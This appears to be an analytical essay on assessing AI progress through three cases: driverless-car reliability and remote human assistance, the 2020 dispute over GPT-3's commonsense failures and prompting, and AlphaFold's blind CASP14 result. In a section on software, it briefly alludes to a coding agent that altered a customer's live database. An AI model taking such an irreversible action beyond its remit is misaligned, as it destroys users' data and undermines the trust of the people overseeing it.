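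Safety takes longer to establish than growth. Americans drive almost 9 billion miles a day and about 35,000 of them die on the roads each year, or one death for roughly every 94 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 37% chance of covering 94 million miles without a death, and a 5% chance of covering about 280 million. By late 2024, all driverless vehicles together had logged 70 million miles, according to an industry figure quoted by Brooks (2025). Less severe crashes are more frequent, so researchers can compare their rates sooner. Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. That is good evidence for the streets Waymo was using then, though it comes from the company and is weak evidence for freeways.

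### Rare situations and the nines

Most driving is routine, and engineers had much of it working early. The delay came largely from what Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the long tail, meaning situations that are individually rare but so numerous that a car in regular service keeps meeting new ones. Brooks saw one outside his house in November 2025. A delivery truck stood on a steep, narrow street with a nine-foot load sticking out over its lift gate, and an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked at the car to make it back up, and it tried again twice before it turned round. He thinks a human driver would have understood the scene and found another way. The car could have injured the man unloading the truck, whereas a language model that misreads an unusual request may waste a few minutes.

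A small error rate at each step also becomes a large chance of failure over a long task, for the same reason that pass^k falls as k grows. The table assumes the steps are independent.

| Success on each step | Chance that 100 steps all succeed | Steps until a failure is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Karpathy calls moving down this table a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and in his experience each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. He estimates that the team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

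Karpathy's rule is that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. If reaching 90% takes a year, reaching 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000 rides, takes five years. A demonstration at the end of the first year therefore comes after a fifth of the work. Progress can then seem to stall, because each year's work prevents fewer failures than the last. Over 100,000 rides, the second year's work prevents 9,000 failures and the fifth year's prevents nine.

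The rule is an engineer's impression, and nobody has measured it. It is plausible because a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as much driving to find, but a team further along usually has more cars and better tools for finding it. These effects may not cancel exactly, though, and a new method might add two nines of reliability at once.

Failures of driverless cars are not independent, because one event can affect many cars at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than workers could answer them, so cars blocked junctions while they waited. An average failure rate does not show the risk of much of the fleet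 having the same problem at once.

### The people behind the cars

Few passengers would have known before the power cut that the cars could request help. Brooks has complained for years that companies leave this out. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) points out that a careful viewer of Waymo's video of its first San Francisco service can see the hands and knees of a safety driver whom the film never mentions. He advises reporters to ask whether an employee is in the car or following behind it, how many cars each remote worker watches, and which streets, hours and weather the company excludes. Similar questions would also suit most demonstrations of AI agents.

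By mid-2026 Brooks counted three groups of people helping Waymo's cars. Customer agents answer passengers' calls, remote staff give the cars instructions, and gig workers go out to do things like shut a door left open. Companies do not advertise how often the remote staff step in, but Brooks cites reports of once every one to two miles in his 2025 scorecard and once every few miles a year later. If they stepped in once every two miles on average, only about 8% of five-mile rides would need no help.

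Brooks's conclusion that the companies have not delivered the driverless car they promised seems too harsh. A remote worker may tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or go round a parked truck, but the car steers and brakes itself, and many requests for help probably concern delays rather than danger. The help matters more to the economics. The case for driverless taxis rested on removing the driver's wages, and a service that needs one remote worker for every car still has to pay one worker per car. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many cars each worker supports and whether that number is rising, neither of which can be worked out from Waymo's ride counts.

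### Performance and competence

Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, gives a general explanation for why demonstrations mislead people. He separates *performance*, what a system does on a particular task, from *competence*, the wider ability that a person who did the same thing would have. His main example is a program that correctly labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that also knows where the baby is in the picture and would recoil from a collage of baby parts, which the program might label "baby". The person could also work out where to hold a bottle to feed the child, which the program could not do.

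Someone who drives smoothly around Palo Alto for half an hour will almost certainly know what to do about a load sticking out of a truck. Karpathy couldn't assume the same of the car after his perfect ride, because its makers had trained and tested it on driving and it had none of a human driver's other knowledge.

The distinction is a reason not to assume that a system has wide competence, but it doesn't show how narrow the competence is or how long it will stay narrow. Later image systems, for example, learned to find the baby in the picture. Brooks has also used the argument to insist that language models cannot reason at all, which is hard to defend now that they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

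### Brooks's own forecasts

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a set of dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. He said his milestones for driverless cars were about sustainable businesses, not demonstrations.

| Prediction | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on hours and weather | 2022 | Chandler in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 |
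| Such services in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Five at the end of 2025, 14 by September 2026 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Very unlikely before then |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that stop wherever the passenger likes | 2032 | Something close to it in San Francisco by January 2025 |
| A freeway lane only for driverless cars | 2021 | None yet |
| A profitable garage where cars park themselves | 2023 | None yet |

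He correctly predicted that driverless cars would spread slowly from city to city, while most companies had badly underestimated how long this would take. On an ordinary reading, he was clearly wrong about when a taxi that stops wherever the passenger likes would arrive. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He did not count it as a plain miss, because people still helped the cars and Waymo was less flexible than a human driver about where it stopped. That year he added a category, "hemming and hawing", for results that look like something he had predicted for later but depend on undisclosed human help.

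The first prediction depends even more on definitions. Brooks refused to count Chandler because Waymo kept remote overseers and would not say whether each of them watched more than one car. He could also have excluded Chandler because it is a suburb. After riding in Cruise's cars in 2022, he called the service "truly driverless", but by January 2024 he no longer counted San Francisco either, because Cruise had admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time. In 2026 he agreed to count remotely assisted taxis towards the 50 cities. This was fair of him, since it made that prediction less likely to prove right, but he did not apply the same standard to the taxi he had forecast for 2032, where it would also have counted against him.

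A "no earlier than" prediction is also easier to get right, because it cannot fail if the event never happens. Brooks's predictions about the freeway lane and the garage were both right, but mainly because hardly anyone tried to build either one. Brooks raised this himself and asked whether he deserved the credit. Even so, his published dates and yearly reviews let readers see exactly where he was wrong, and most AI forecasters have not offered that much.

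### Whether software will take as long

Karpathy thinks the gap between demonstration and product exists wherever mistakes do serious harm, including in serious software. A hobbyist can tolerate a program that sometimes crashes, but one careless line in a program that holds the personal data of millions of people can expose all of it. A coding system for that kind of work therefore needs reliability similar to a driverless car's.

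The comparison with cars is misleading for much other software, though, because a program can often test its work and start over, while a car can't retake a turn it has misjudged. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, a test catches every failure, and the system can retry each failed step once. If the two tries are independent, the success rate per step rises to 99.99%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 99%. The gain is smaller in practice because systems often repeat their mistakes and tests miss some failures.

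A software developer can also send a better version to every user within a day, while Waymo has to build cars and win over cities one at a time. Faster distribution removes one cause of delay, but users still have to change how they work. Brooks gives the example of IPv6, an internet addressing system that engineers defined in 1996 because the old one was running out of addresses. There was no technical obstacle to switching, but about 99% of traffic still used the old system in 2014.

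The driving timetable is therefore a poor guide to software in general, but a better one to software whose actions nobody can undo. The same coding agent can do both kinds of work. A failure wastes a few seconds of computing when the agent drafts a function that a test suite will check, but the agent has only one try when it has permission to change a live database, as in the case of Replit's customer.

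## GPT-3 in 2020 and the quarrel over what its failures showed

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that could attempt a new task after reading a few examples of it. By summer, people with early access were publishing its poems, its code and some of its foolish answers to simple questions. The philosopher David Chalmers called it "one of the most interesting and important AI systems ever produced" in *Philosophers On GPT-3* (2020). Others thought its mistakes showed that it understood nothing.

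### One model, many tasks

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in about 300 billion tokens of text, mostly from the web. Until then, researchers usually trained such models again for each task, using thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) skipped that step. They typically put 10 to 100 solved examples in the prompt, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continued the pattern. They used the same parameters for translation and arithmetic.

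The examples partly serve to explain what the task is. In LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 had no way of knowing that the answer should be a single word. When Brown and colleagues laid out solved passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, its accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. With only one solved passage it was 72.5%, perhaps because one is too few to establish the pattern. Examples also helped on three tests of general knowledge:

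| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| WebQuestions | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Natural Questions | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |

The scores are long out of date, but the differences between the columns still matter. Someone who tested GPT-3 on WebQuestions without giving it examples would have seen only about a third as many correct answers as someone who included them.

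GPT-3's 2019 predecessor, GPT-2, had scored only 4% on Natural Questions without special training, so GPT-3's score was a large gain. GPT-3 still trailed the best specially trained systems on many tests, and it did poorly at judging whether one statement follows from another. A bug had left some test questions in its training data. Brown and colleagues estimated the effect and marked or withheld the results they thought it might have inflated.

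### The scaling curves

Four months earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had measured how a model's predictions improve as it grows. If p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, its *loss* is the average of −ln p over a long text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a lower loss means better predictions. The researchers trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, given enough data, the loss closely followed

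L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling N lowers the loss by about 5%. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, for which the formula gives a reduction of about 30%. A similar formula for computing power gives a reduction of about 11% for every tenfold increase.

These figures gave reason to expect slow and expensive progress, but the progress was also very regular. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of increasing size, and the trend with computing power continued for another two orders of magnitude with little deviation. GPT-3 was therefore a successful test of a previously published pattern.

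The independent writer Gwern Branwen admitted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that he had expected the curves to start bending by about 100 billion parameters. They had not, and he concluded that models with trillions of parameters would be feasible and worth building. GPT-3 had cost roughly $5 million to train, a small sum for a government or a large company. In his notes on writing poetry with the model, Gwern reported that, by his rough count, he had to read 50 to 100 of GPT-2's poems to find one worth keeping but only about five of GPT-3's, though he was the only judge of their quality.

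The curves had limits as evidence. Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory of why the curves held, and knew they had to level off eventually. Their formulas for data and for computing began to contradict each other at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer that does 10^15 operations a second.) Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days by Gwern's figures, so it was already near the point where the forecast might fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still advises treating any scaling law as a local empirical model.

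Kaplan and colleagues also said researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss led to better performance on useful tasks, and warned that smooth improvement in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do. This is roughly what happened with GPT-3. Its loss was close to what the curve predicted, but it was far better than GPT-2 at picking up tasks from a prompt.

### The questions GPT-3 got wrong

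Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested whether GPT-3 had common sense and published six of its failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). In one prompt, you absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, cannot smell it because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned how words relate to one another but nothing about the world, and that more data would make such a model more fluent but not trustworthy.

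Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3 through a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, because OpenAI had not given them access. They published all 157 runs in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, and scored them as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the questions to be hard, and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used a version of GPT-3. They dropped any question the game answered reasonably, and kept no record of how many they dropped.

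Marcus and Davis published every run, so readers can check how consistent each failure was. Summers-Stay ran most questions twice, once at a *temperature* of zero, where the model always chooses the most probable continuation, and once with some randomness. The door-sawing answer came from the first setting. With the second, GPT-3 wrote that you would have to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis counted as a success. For a question about lemonade stirred with a cigarette, the article printed a run that changed the subject to the history of a cremation association. In the other run, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which they also counted as a success. These two failures are fair evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable but weak evidence that it lacked the relevant knowledge.

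The grape juice question is a better example for the critics. GPT-3 failed it at both settings, and the full record includes versions with other ingredients. At temperature zero, the drinker ended up in hospital after adding bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and died after adding grape juice. Marcus and Davis counted the first three as successes, but the model may just have been supplying the usual ending to a story about a suspicious drink. A set of questions that differ only in the ingredient is more informative than any one of them, because it shows whether the answer depends on the ingredient as it should.

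### Lacker's nonsense questions

Gwern replied that a sample of a model's output can show that the model has some knowledge, but cannot show that it lacks it. He compared such tests to an IQ test, which a child can easily fail out of boredom or dislike of the examiner but can hardly ace by accident. In his experience, GPT-3's errors usually had one of four causes: the prompt could not hold enough text, the prompt was badly written, the model received text in chunks that hid individual letters and digits, or random sampling had picked a poor continuation. He also noted that writers normally include details because they matter. By that reasoning, the drinker's cold in the grape-juice question suggests a story about poison.

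The best-documented case began when the programmer Kevin Lacker tested GPT-3 with the prompt that OpenAI suggested for questions and answers (*Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Lacker 2020). The prompt contained five factual questions, such as who won the World Series in 1995, each with a correct answer. GPT-3 then answered many ordinary questions well, including how many eyes a giraffe has and who was president in 1801.

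Lacker then asked GPT-3 how many eyes the sun has, and it answered one. When he asked how to "sporgle a morgle", it answered that you use a sporgle. It also answered that there are three bonks in a quoit and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. He asked whether it understood these questions, and it replied that it did.

Every question in Lacker's prompt had a straightforward answer, so the prompt gave GPT-3 no example of rejecting a question. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, added an introduction describing a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. He also added two nonsense questions with that reply. Sabeti (2020), in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, used this prompt to ask how many bonks are in a quoit, and GPT-3 now replied "yo be real". It gave "yo" a 35.91% probability of being the first word,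 against 17.50% for "A", which would have led to the claim that a quoit has two bonks.

Arram Sabeti then wrote a longer prompt with eight sensible questions and five nonsensical ones, and set the temperature to zero. GPT-3 marked 14 of 15 further nonsense questions as nonsense and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The second figure is needed because a model that replied "yo be real" to every question would have caught all the nonsense.

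The second figure is a little generous. GPT-3 at first rejected a question about how a computer hard drive works, apparently because both of the "how" questions in the prompt were nonsense. Sabeti added two sensible ones, got a correct answer and counted it. He also rewrote the prompt's nonsense questions as sensible ones with similar wording, and GPT-3 rejected six of the eight rewrites, including one asking why Hawaii has so many rainbows. He left those out of the total. GPT-3 also rejected half of the sensible questions that it could not have answered, such as what Larry Page's email password is.

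GPT-3 could therefore separate much nonsense from sense, which Lacker's test had not shown, but it did so partly by superficial resemblance to the examples. Lacker had correctly described its behaviour with the standard prompt, which would still have produced the answer about the sun, and had warned that other prompts might change that behaviour drastically.

### When a failure counts

A wrong answer shows that a model is unreliable under the test's conditions, but whether it also counts against the model's capability depends on what else could have caused it. Even GPT-3's developers had underestimated it in places. Gwern cites later work in which a plain French-to-English prompt with no examples produced better translations than the ten-example prompt in OpenAI's paper. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, OpenAI had reported a score below chance, and better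 prompting raised it above 70%.

A model's settings can also make test results misleading. Repeating a test at temperature zero adds no evidence. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* points out that at this setting a model may give the same wrong answer every time, even if it would almost always be right when it generated several answers and ranked them.

Gwern's own parity test, in which GPT-3 had to tell whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, is a good example of a failure that does count against the model. He gave GPT-3 more and more solved examples and checked the probabilities it gave the two possible answers, so bad luck in sampling could not explain the result. The probabilities stayed at almost exactly 50:50, which means the model was learning nothing from the examples. The test is still little evidence of whether GPT-3 could have found the answer in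 stages. Other users had found that it could solve some arithmetic problems only when the prompt led it through the working.

Sabeti went further in another post, *GPT-3* (2020), writing that when the model fails at a task, this only proves that the prompt did not work. If that were true, no failure could count against any capability, because there is always another prompt to try. Gwern's standard, whether any prompt works, has the same problem and is also too easy to meet. If ten prompts each produce a random answer to a yes-or-no question, the chance that at least one is right is 99.9%. This is pass@k again, with prompts in place of tries, and the person choosing the successful prompt already knows the answer.

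When Marcus and Davis introduced the grape-juice story as a question about dangerous mixtures and offered two answers, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". One correct choice between two options is weak evidence, and a fairer test would use the same wording for bleach and other liquids. Their main objection was that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This is a serious problem for users, who usually ask because they don't know the answer. The objection is less persuasive as an argument about the model's knowledge, since people also understand some wordings of a question and misread others.

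People who answer a GPT-3 failure with "prompt it better" can test that claim by settling on a prompt in advance, trying it on questions they did not use to write it, and counting every answer. Brown and colleagues followed a similar rule where they could, choosing the number of examples in the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. If people who know the model well have made a reasonable number of attempts and all have failed, the sensible conclusion, until someone finds a prompt that works, is that the model probably lacks the ability.

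### The same questions two years later

In March 2022 Gary Smith, another critic of AI, gave GPT-3 two of the Marcus and Davis questions and got sensible answers. According to *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), he suspected that OpenAI's contractors were correcting its answers by hand. OpenAI denied this, and Smith later said he had been mistaken. The company had hired about 40 contractors, but to produce examples for further training. Smith's two questions, about the dining table and the lemonade, were poor evidence of improvement because GPT-3 had already answered them acceptably in one of its runs in 2020.

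That June the blogger Scott Alexander tried a newer version of GPT-3 on all six questions from the article and gave it 4.5 out of 6 (Alexander, 2022, *My Bet*). It now passed the questions about the grape juice, the table, the lemonade and clothes left at a dry cleaner's. He gave it half a mark for a question about a lawyer who considers wearing a bathing suit to court, and none for one about a muddled conversation about buying a toy. It also got between five and seven of nine questions right that GPT-2 had failed. Alexander tried similar questions too, to check that OpenAI had not added the published ones by hand.

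Alexander concluded that each larger model tends to correct the failures critics found in the last one. But retesting only the failures was bound to bias the result towards improvement. If an unchanged model answered each of the six questions correctly half the time, it would have a 34% chance of getting at least four right on a second attempt. Marcus reported in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) that Davis reran the full set of questions and found a much smaller gain. The newer version gave fewer absurd answers and corrected some mistakes, but it also made some new ones. It had also had the further training, so Alexander's results cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of size.

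### Who was right about what

Marcus and Davis were right that GPT-3 was unreliable and that its fluent writing could hide this, and right to publish its successes along with its failures. But the failures did not justify their conclusion that the model had learned nothing about the world. Questions like theirs soon became a poor guide to the limits of the best language models.

In 2022 Marcus accepted that the newer models did better, but saw "zero qualitative change". He offered to bet that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of physical and causal reasoning within a day. They probably would have, but the bet set no limit on how rare those failures could be, so winning it would have been weak evidence about how capable GPT-4 was. Critics are hard to refute if they only need to find another failure, just as defenders are if they can always ask for another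 prompt. But in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that he had never claimed such failures "prove" that statistical AI is a dead end.

A more specific sceptical forecast turned out worse. *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their gains in abstract reasoning. Language models have since proved open mathematical theorems. But their developers have added other kinds of training and tools, so this success does not show that scaling up text prediction would have been enough. The psychologist Steven Pinker remained sceptical but admitted, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, that large models had refuted his intuitions about what such networks could do.

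Gwern was right that better models would follow, and in May 2022 he reported in *Scaling hypothesis revisited* that the curves had still not bent. He had looked at how performance changed across many models, how often he had to discard GPT-3's output, and whether anyone could afford the next increase in size. These were better grounds for a forecast than good or bad answers from one model. But the curves didn't show when particular abilities would appear, and in 2020 Gwern himself asked how anyone could predict which would emerge and when.

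## AlphaFold in the blind test of 2020

In 2020 AlphaFold, a machine-learning program from the London laboratory DeepMind, competed in CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. On 30 November the organisers announced that it had largely solved the problem for single proteins, and most specialists accepted the result almost at once.

### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of about twenty kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence cheaply from the gene, but measuring the shape takes expensive equipment and sometimes years of work. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), reports 180 million known sequences but about 170,000 known shapes.

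The biochemist Christian Anfinsen argued in 1972 that a protein's amino acid sequence should fully determine its shape, so a computer ought to be able to work out the shape from the sequence. But it cannot do so by trying every possible shape. Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein could take 10^300 shapes. A computer that checked 10^18 of them a second would need 10^282 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

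The approach that eventually worked relies on evidence from evolution. Related proteins in different species have similar shapes but slightly different sequences. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one often requires a matching change at the other. In 2018 DeepMind's first AlphaFold used a neural network to predict the distances between positions, and a separate procedure then built a shape to fit them. The 2020 version used a single network to go from the sequences to the finished shape, so DeepMind could train it directly on errors in the shape. The network also refined its prediction many times.

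### How CASP keeps the answers secret

A group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994, when researchers were reporting rapid progress that nobody could reproduce in practical work. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that some of these successes may have been "postdiction", in which the researchers already knew the protein shape they were predicting.

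Every two years the organisers of CASP ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have just measured but not published, or are about to measure. The organisers send teams only the proteins' sequences. Teams usually have three weeks to return their predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors, who know each team only by a number, then compare the predictions with the measured shapes, and CASP publishes all the results. In 2020, 97 research groups took part, according to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021).

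The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and calculates

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

where P1 is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of the right place, P2 the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom.) If the four percentages are 60, 85, 95 and 100, the score is 85.

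A score of about 20 is no better than chance. At 50 the overall shape is right, and above 80 most of the details are too. CASP treats scores above 90 as comparable to laboratory results, because the remaining differences are about as large as the measurement errors. Lupas and colleagues, who helped assess the 2020 contest, put that threshold at 95.

The hardest targets are proteins with no detectable similarity to any known structure. For these, CASP publishes the average score of the best models any team submitted, while AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) gives the median score for the best single team.

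| Contest | Best models from any team | Best team's median |
|---|---|---|
| CASP12 (2016) | 52.9 | about 40 |
| CASP13 (2018) | 65.7 | just under 60 |
| CASP14 (2020) | about 85 | 87.0 |

The 85 is the endpoint of CASP's trend line for difficult proteins, so it is not strictly comparable with the averages above it. Across all targets, AlphaFold's median score in 2020 was 92.4. About two-thirds of its models scored above 90, and other teams outscored it on only four targets.

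### Why the assessors could decide so quickly

Before the scores were made public, the organisers had already considered whether cheating could explain them. At an online meeting in August 2020, the assessor Nick Grishin said that group 427, whose identity the assessors did not know, was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues suggested a test. For almost a decade they had had X-ray data on a protein from a microbe's membrane but could not work out its shape. A sufficiently accurate prediction would supply the missing information, and nobody could have leaked the structure because it was still unknown. Using the model from group 427, which turned out to be DeepMind, they solved the structure readily.

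This was stronger evidence than a high score because the prediction had done something biologists needed. AlphaFold's models helped to solve four structures during the contest, but CASP later found that other teams' models would also have worked for some of them.

An easy set of proteins could also have produced high scores. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had entered a rival method in 2018, worried about this until he saw that the organisers had rated the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous few contests. The second-best team's much lower scores on the same proteins also suggested that the targets were not easy. AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, accepted that DeepMind had solved the problem for single proteins, although the result made parts of his own research obsolete. He complained that DeepMind had explained very little about its method, but because the test was blind,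 he could judge the predictions without knowing how the program made them.

DeepMind's staff had up to three weeks for each protein and could intervene in the predictions, because the company did not enter the test as an automatic server. Its chart for the hardest targets also counts only the best of five models for each protein, which is a mild form of pass@k. These allowances matter less now that biologists have used AlphaFold widely on their own problems. In July 2022 DeepMind released predictions for nearly all catalogued proteins.

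### How many years of progress at once

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has a method for measuring how far a result departs from the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) expresses a jump, or *discontinuity*, as the number of years by which it came early:

jump in years = (new score − last score) / earlier gain per year − years since last score

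Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and is now 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It calls the jump "robust" if the new point also lies clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend.

Large, robust jumps are uncommon. The group found them in 12 of 38 technological trends, all of which it had picked because they seemed likely to contain jumps. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy per weight of explosive. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made computer science researchers take neural networks seriously, was less than ten years ahead, though that comparison used only two years of earlier contest data.

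AI Impacts last substantially updated that collection in April 2020, before AlphaFold's result, but the same calculation is easy to do for CASP. According to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*, the best overall median was 47 in 1994 and about 60 in 2002. It stayed near 60 until 2018, when AlphaFold raised it by more than 10%, to roughly 66. By 2020 it had risen about 26 more points, to 92.4.

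| Earlier period used as the baseline | Gain per year | Size of the 2020 jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2018 | 3.0 points | 7 years |
| 1994 to 2018 | 0.8 points | 31 years |
| 2002 to 2018 | 0.4 points | 68 years |

Every row describes the same jump, but the choice of baseline changes its estimated size tenfold. The baseline in the first row is a single two-year gain, which AlphaFold also made. The baseline in the last row starts just as progress stalled, which makes the jump look as big as possible. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* advises against adopting a faster trend after only one fast step. That advice favours a longer baseline here, which gives a moderate jump of some decades.

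The same method gives a very different result for the hardest proteins. The best team's median score on them rose from about 40 in 2016 to about 58 in 2018, or 9 points a year. It rose another 29 points by 2020, which is 3.2 years of progress at that rate in two years, so the jump put the field only a little over one year ahead of the trend. A short baseline is easier to defend here because progress on these proteins had already sped up before 2018.

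GDT_TS cannot go above 100, so a gain of a few points near the top may be worth more than the same gain lower down. If error is the distance from a perfect score, it fell by 15% in 2018, from 40 to 34, and by 78% in 2020, from 34 to 7.6. If we assume that the earlier trend was a constant percentage fall in error each year, the jump in the table's first row grows from 7 years to 16.

The claim that AlphaFold was "30 years ahead of its time" therefore depends as much on the baseline as on AlphaFold. But the 2020 gain exceeded what any of these trends would have predicted, and it surprised people who knew the field well. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi (2018) had estimated that the first AlphaFold made about 1.8 contests' worth of progress in one, judged by the recent rate, and warned readers to treat such a recent baseline very sceptically. He later recalled that he had not expected most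 scores to pass 90 until the late 2020s, though he had not published that forecast.

Forecasters had some warning of the 2018 gain. Programs had been getting better at predicting which parts of a protein chain touch, which made the protein's shape easier to predict. The best team's precision in predicting these contacts rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. But it did not rise noticeably in 2020, when the accuracy of the predicted shapes rose most, so a forecaster who relied on this measure would not have anticipated the second AlphaFold's gain.

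### What became of the objections

Critics at the time pointed out that most proteins work in groups, while AlphaFold had predicted them one at a time. CASP's organisers agreed, and their press release announcing the result, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), named protein complexes as a next frontier. Progress on complexes had been small that year, but in 2022 new methods nearly doubled the accuracy of predicted contacts between chains. The speed of that improvement supports AlQuraishi's earlier argument that such problems were now matters of engineering.

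AlphaFold also predicts only a protein's finished shape, not how the chain folds into it or how the protein later moves and changes. This objection still stands, since better predictions of complexes are also predictions of end states. It is a good reason not to say that AlphaFold solved "protein folding", but it does not count against the CASP result, because CASP tested predictions of shape.

AlphaFold's accuracy also varied, though less than the scores alone suggest. Only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. Three of those proteins were parts of complexes, and laboratories had measured the other two with a technique often used for proteins that have no single fixed shape. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the best predictions for one of these two matched the raw laboratory data better than the laboratory's own structure did. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part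 of a prediction is, which gives users some warning of bad predictions. By 2024 scores for single proteins had stopped rising, and *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025) suggests that the predictions were about as close to the measured shapes as they could get.

AlphaFold's value for drug discovery is harder to judge. A drug usually binds to a small pocket in a protein, and AlQuraishi had warned in 2018 that a score averaged over the whole chain can hide errors there. New drugs commonly take more than ten years to reach patients, so approvals by 2026 could hardly show what a tool from 2020 contributed.

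Researchers have already measured AlphaFold's effect on laboratory work. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) linked 550,000 publications to AlphaFold, directly or indirectly, and estimated that 218,000 articles used elements of it in their methods. Scientists who built on it submitted new experimental structures at a 45% to 49% higher rate. Some of that difference may exist because productive laboratories adopt new tools faster.

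Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reduce this problem by comparing proteins that AlphaFold predicted well with proteins it predicted badly. Laboratories deposited 41% more experimental structures for proteins fully covered by usable predictions, and 64% more follow-up structures for those they had already studied. AlphaFold thus increased experimental work, but drew it towards proteins close to what biologists already knew.

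In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins. The prize confirmed how highly scientists valued the work, but it added little to the evidence from the 2020 contest that AlphaFold could predict protein shapes.

### Why few results are this easy to recognise

CASP had an unusually good supply of questions because laboratories measure new protein shapes for their own purposes, which regularly gives the organisers problems whose answers are not in anyone's training data. The right answer does not depend on a judge's taste, and measurement error provides a natural standard for a good enough prediction. The contest task is also very close to what biologists want done. If anything it is harder, since *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that a newly measured protein picked at random would on average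 be easier to predict than most CASP targets. By 2020 there were also 26 years of earlier scores for comparison.

The other systems discussed so far had only some of these advantages. SHRDLU faced no outside test, GPT-3's critics picked their own questions, and no rival has to drive the same trips as Waymo. Exams such as the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad provide new problems and official marking, though someone still has to control the conditions under which an AI system takes them.

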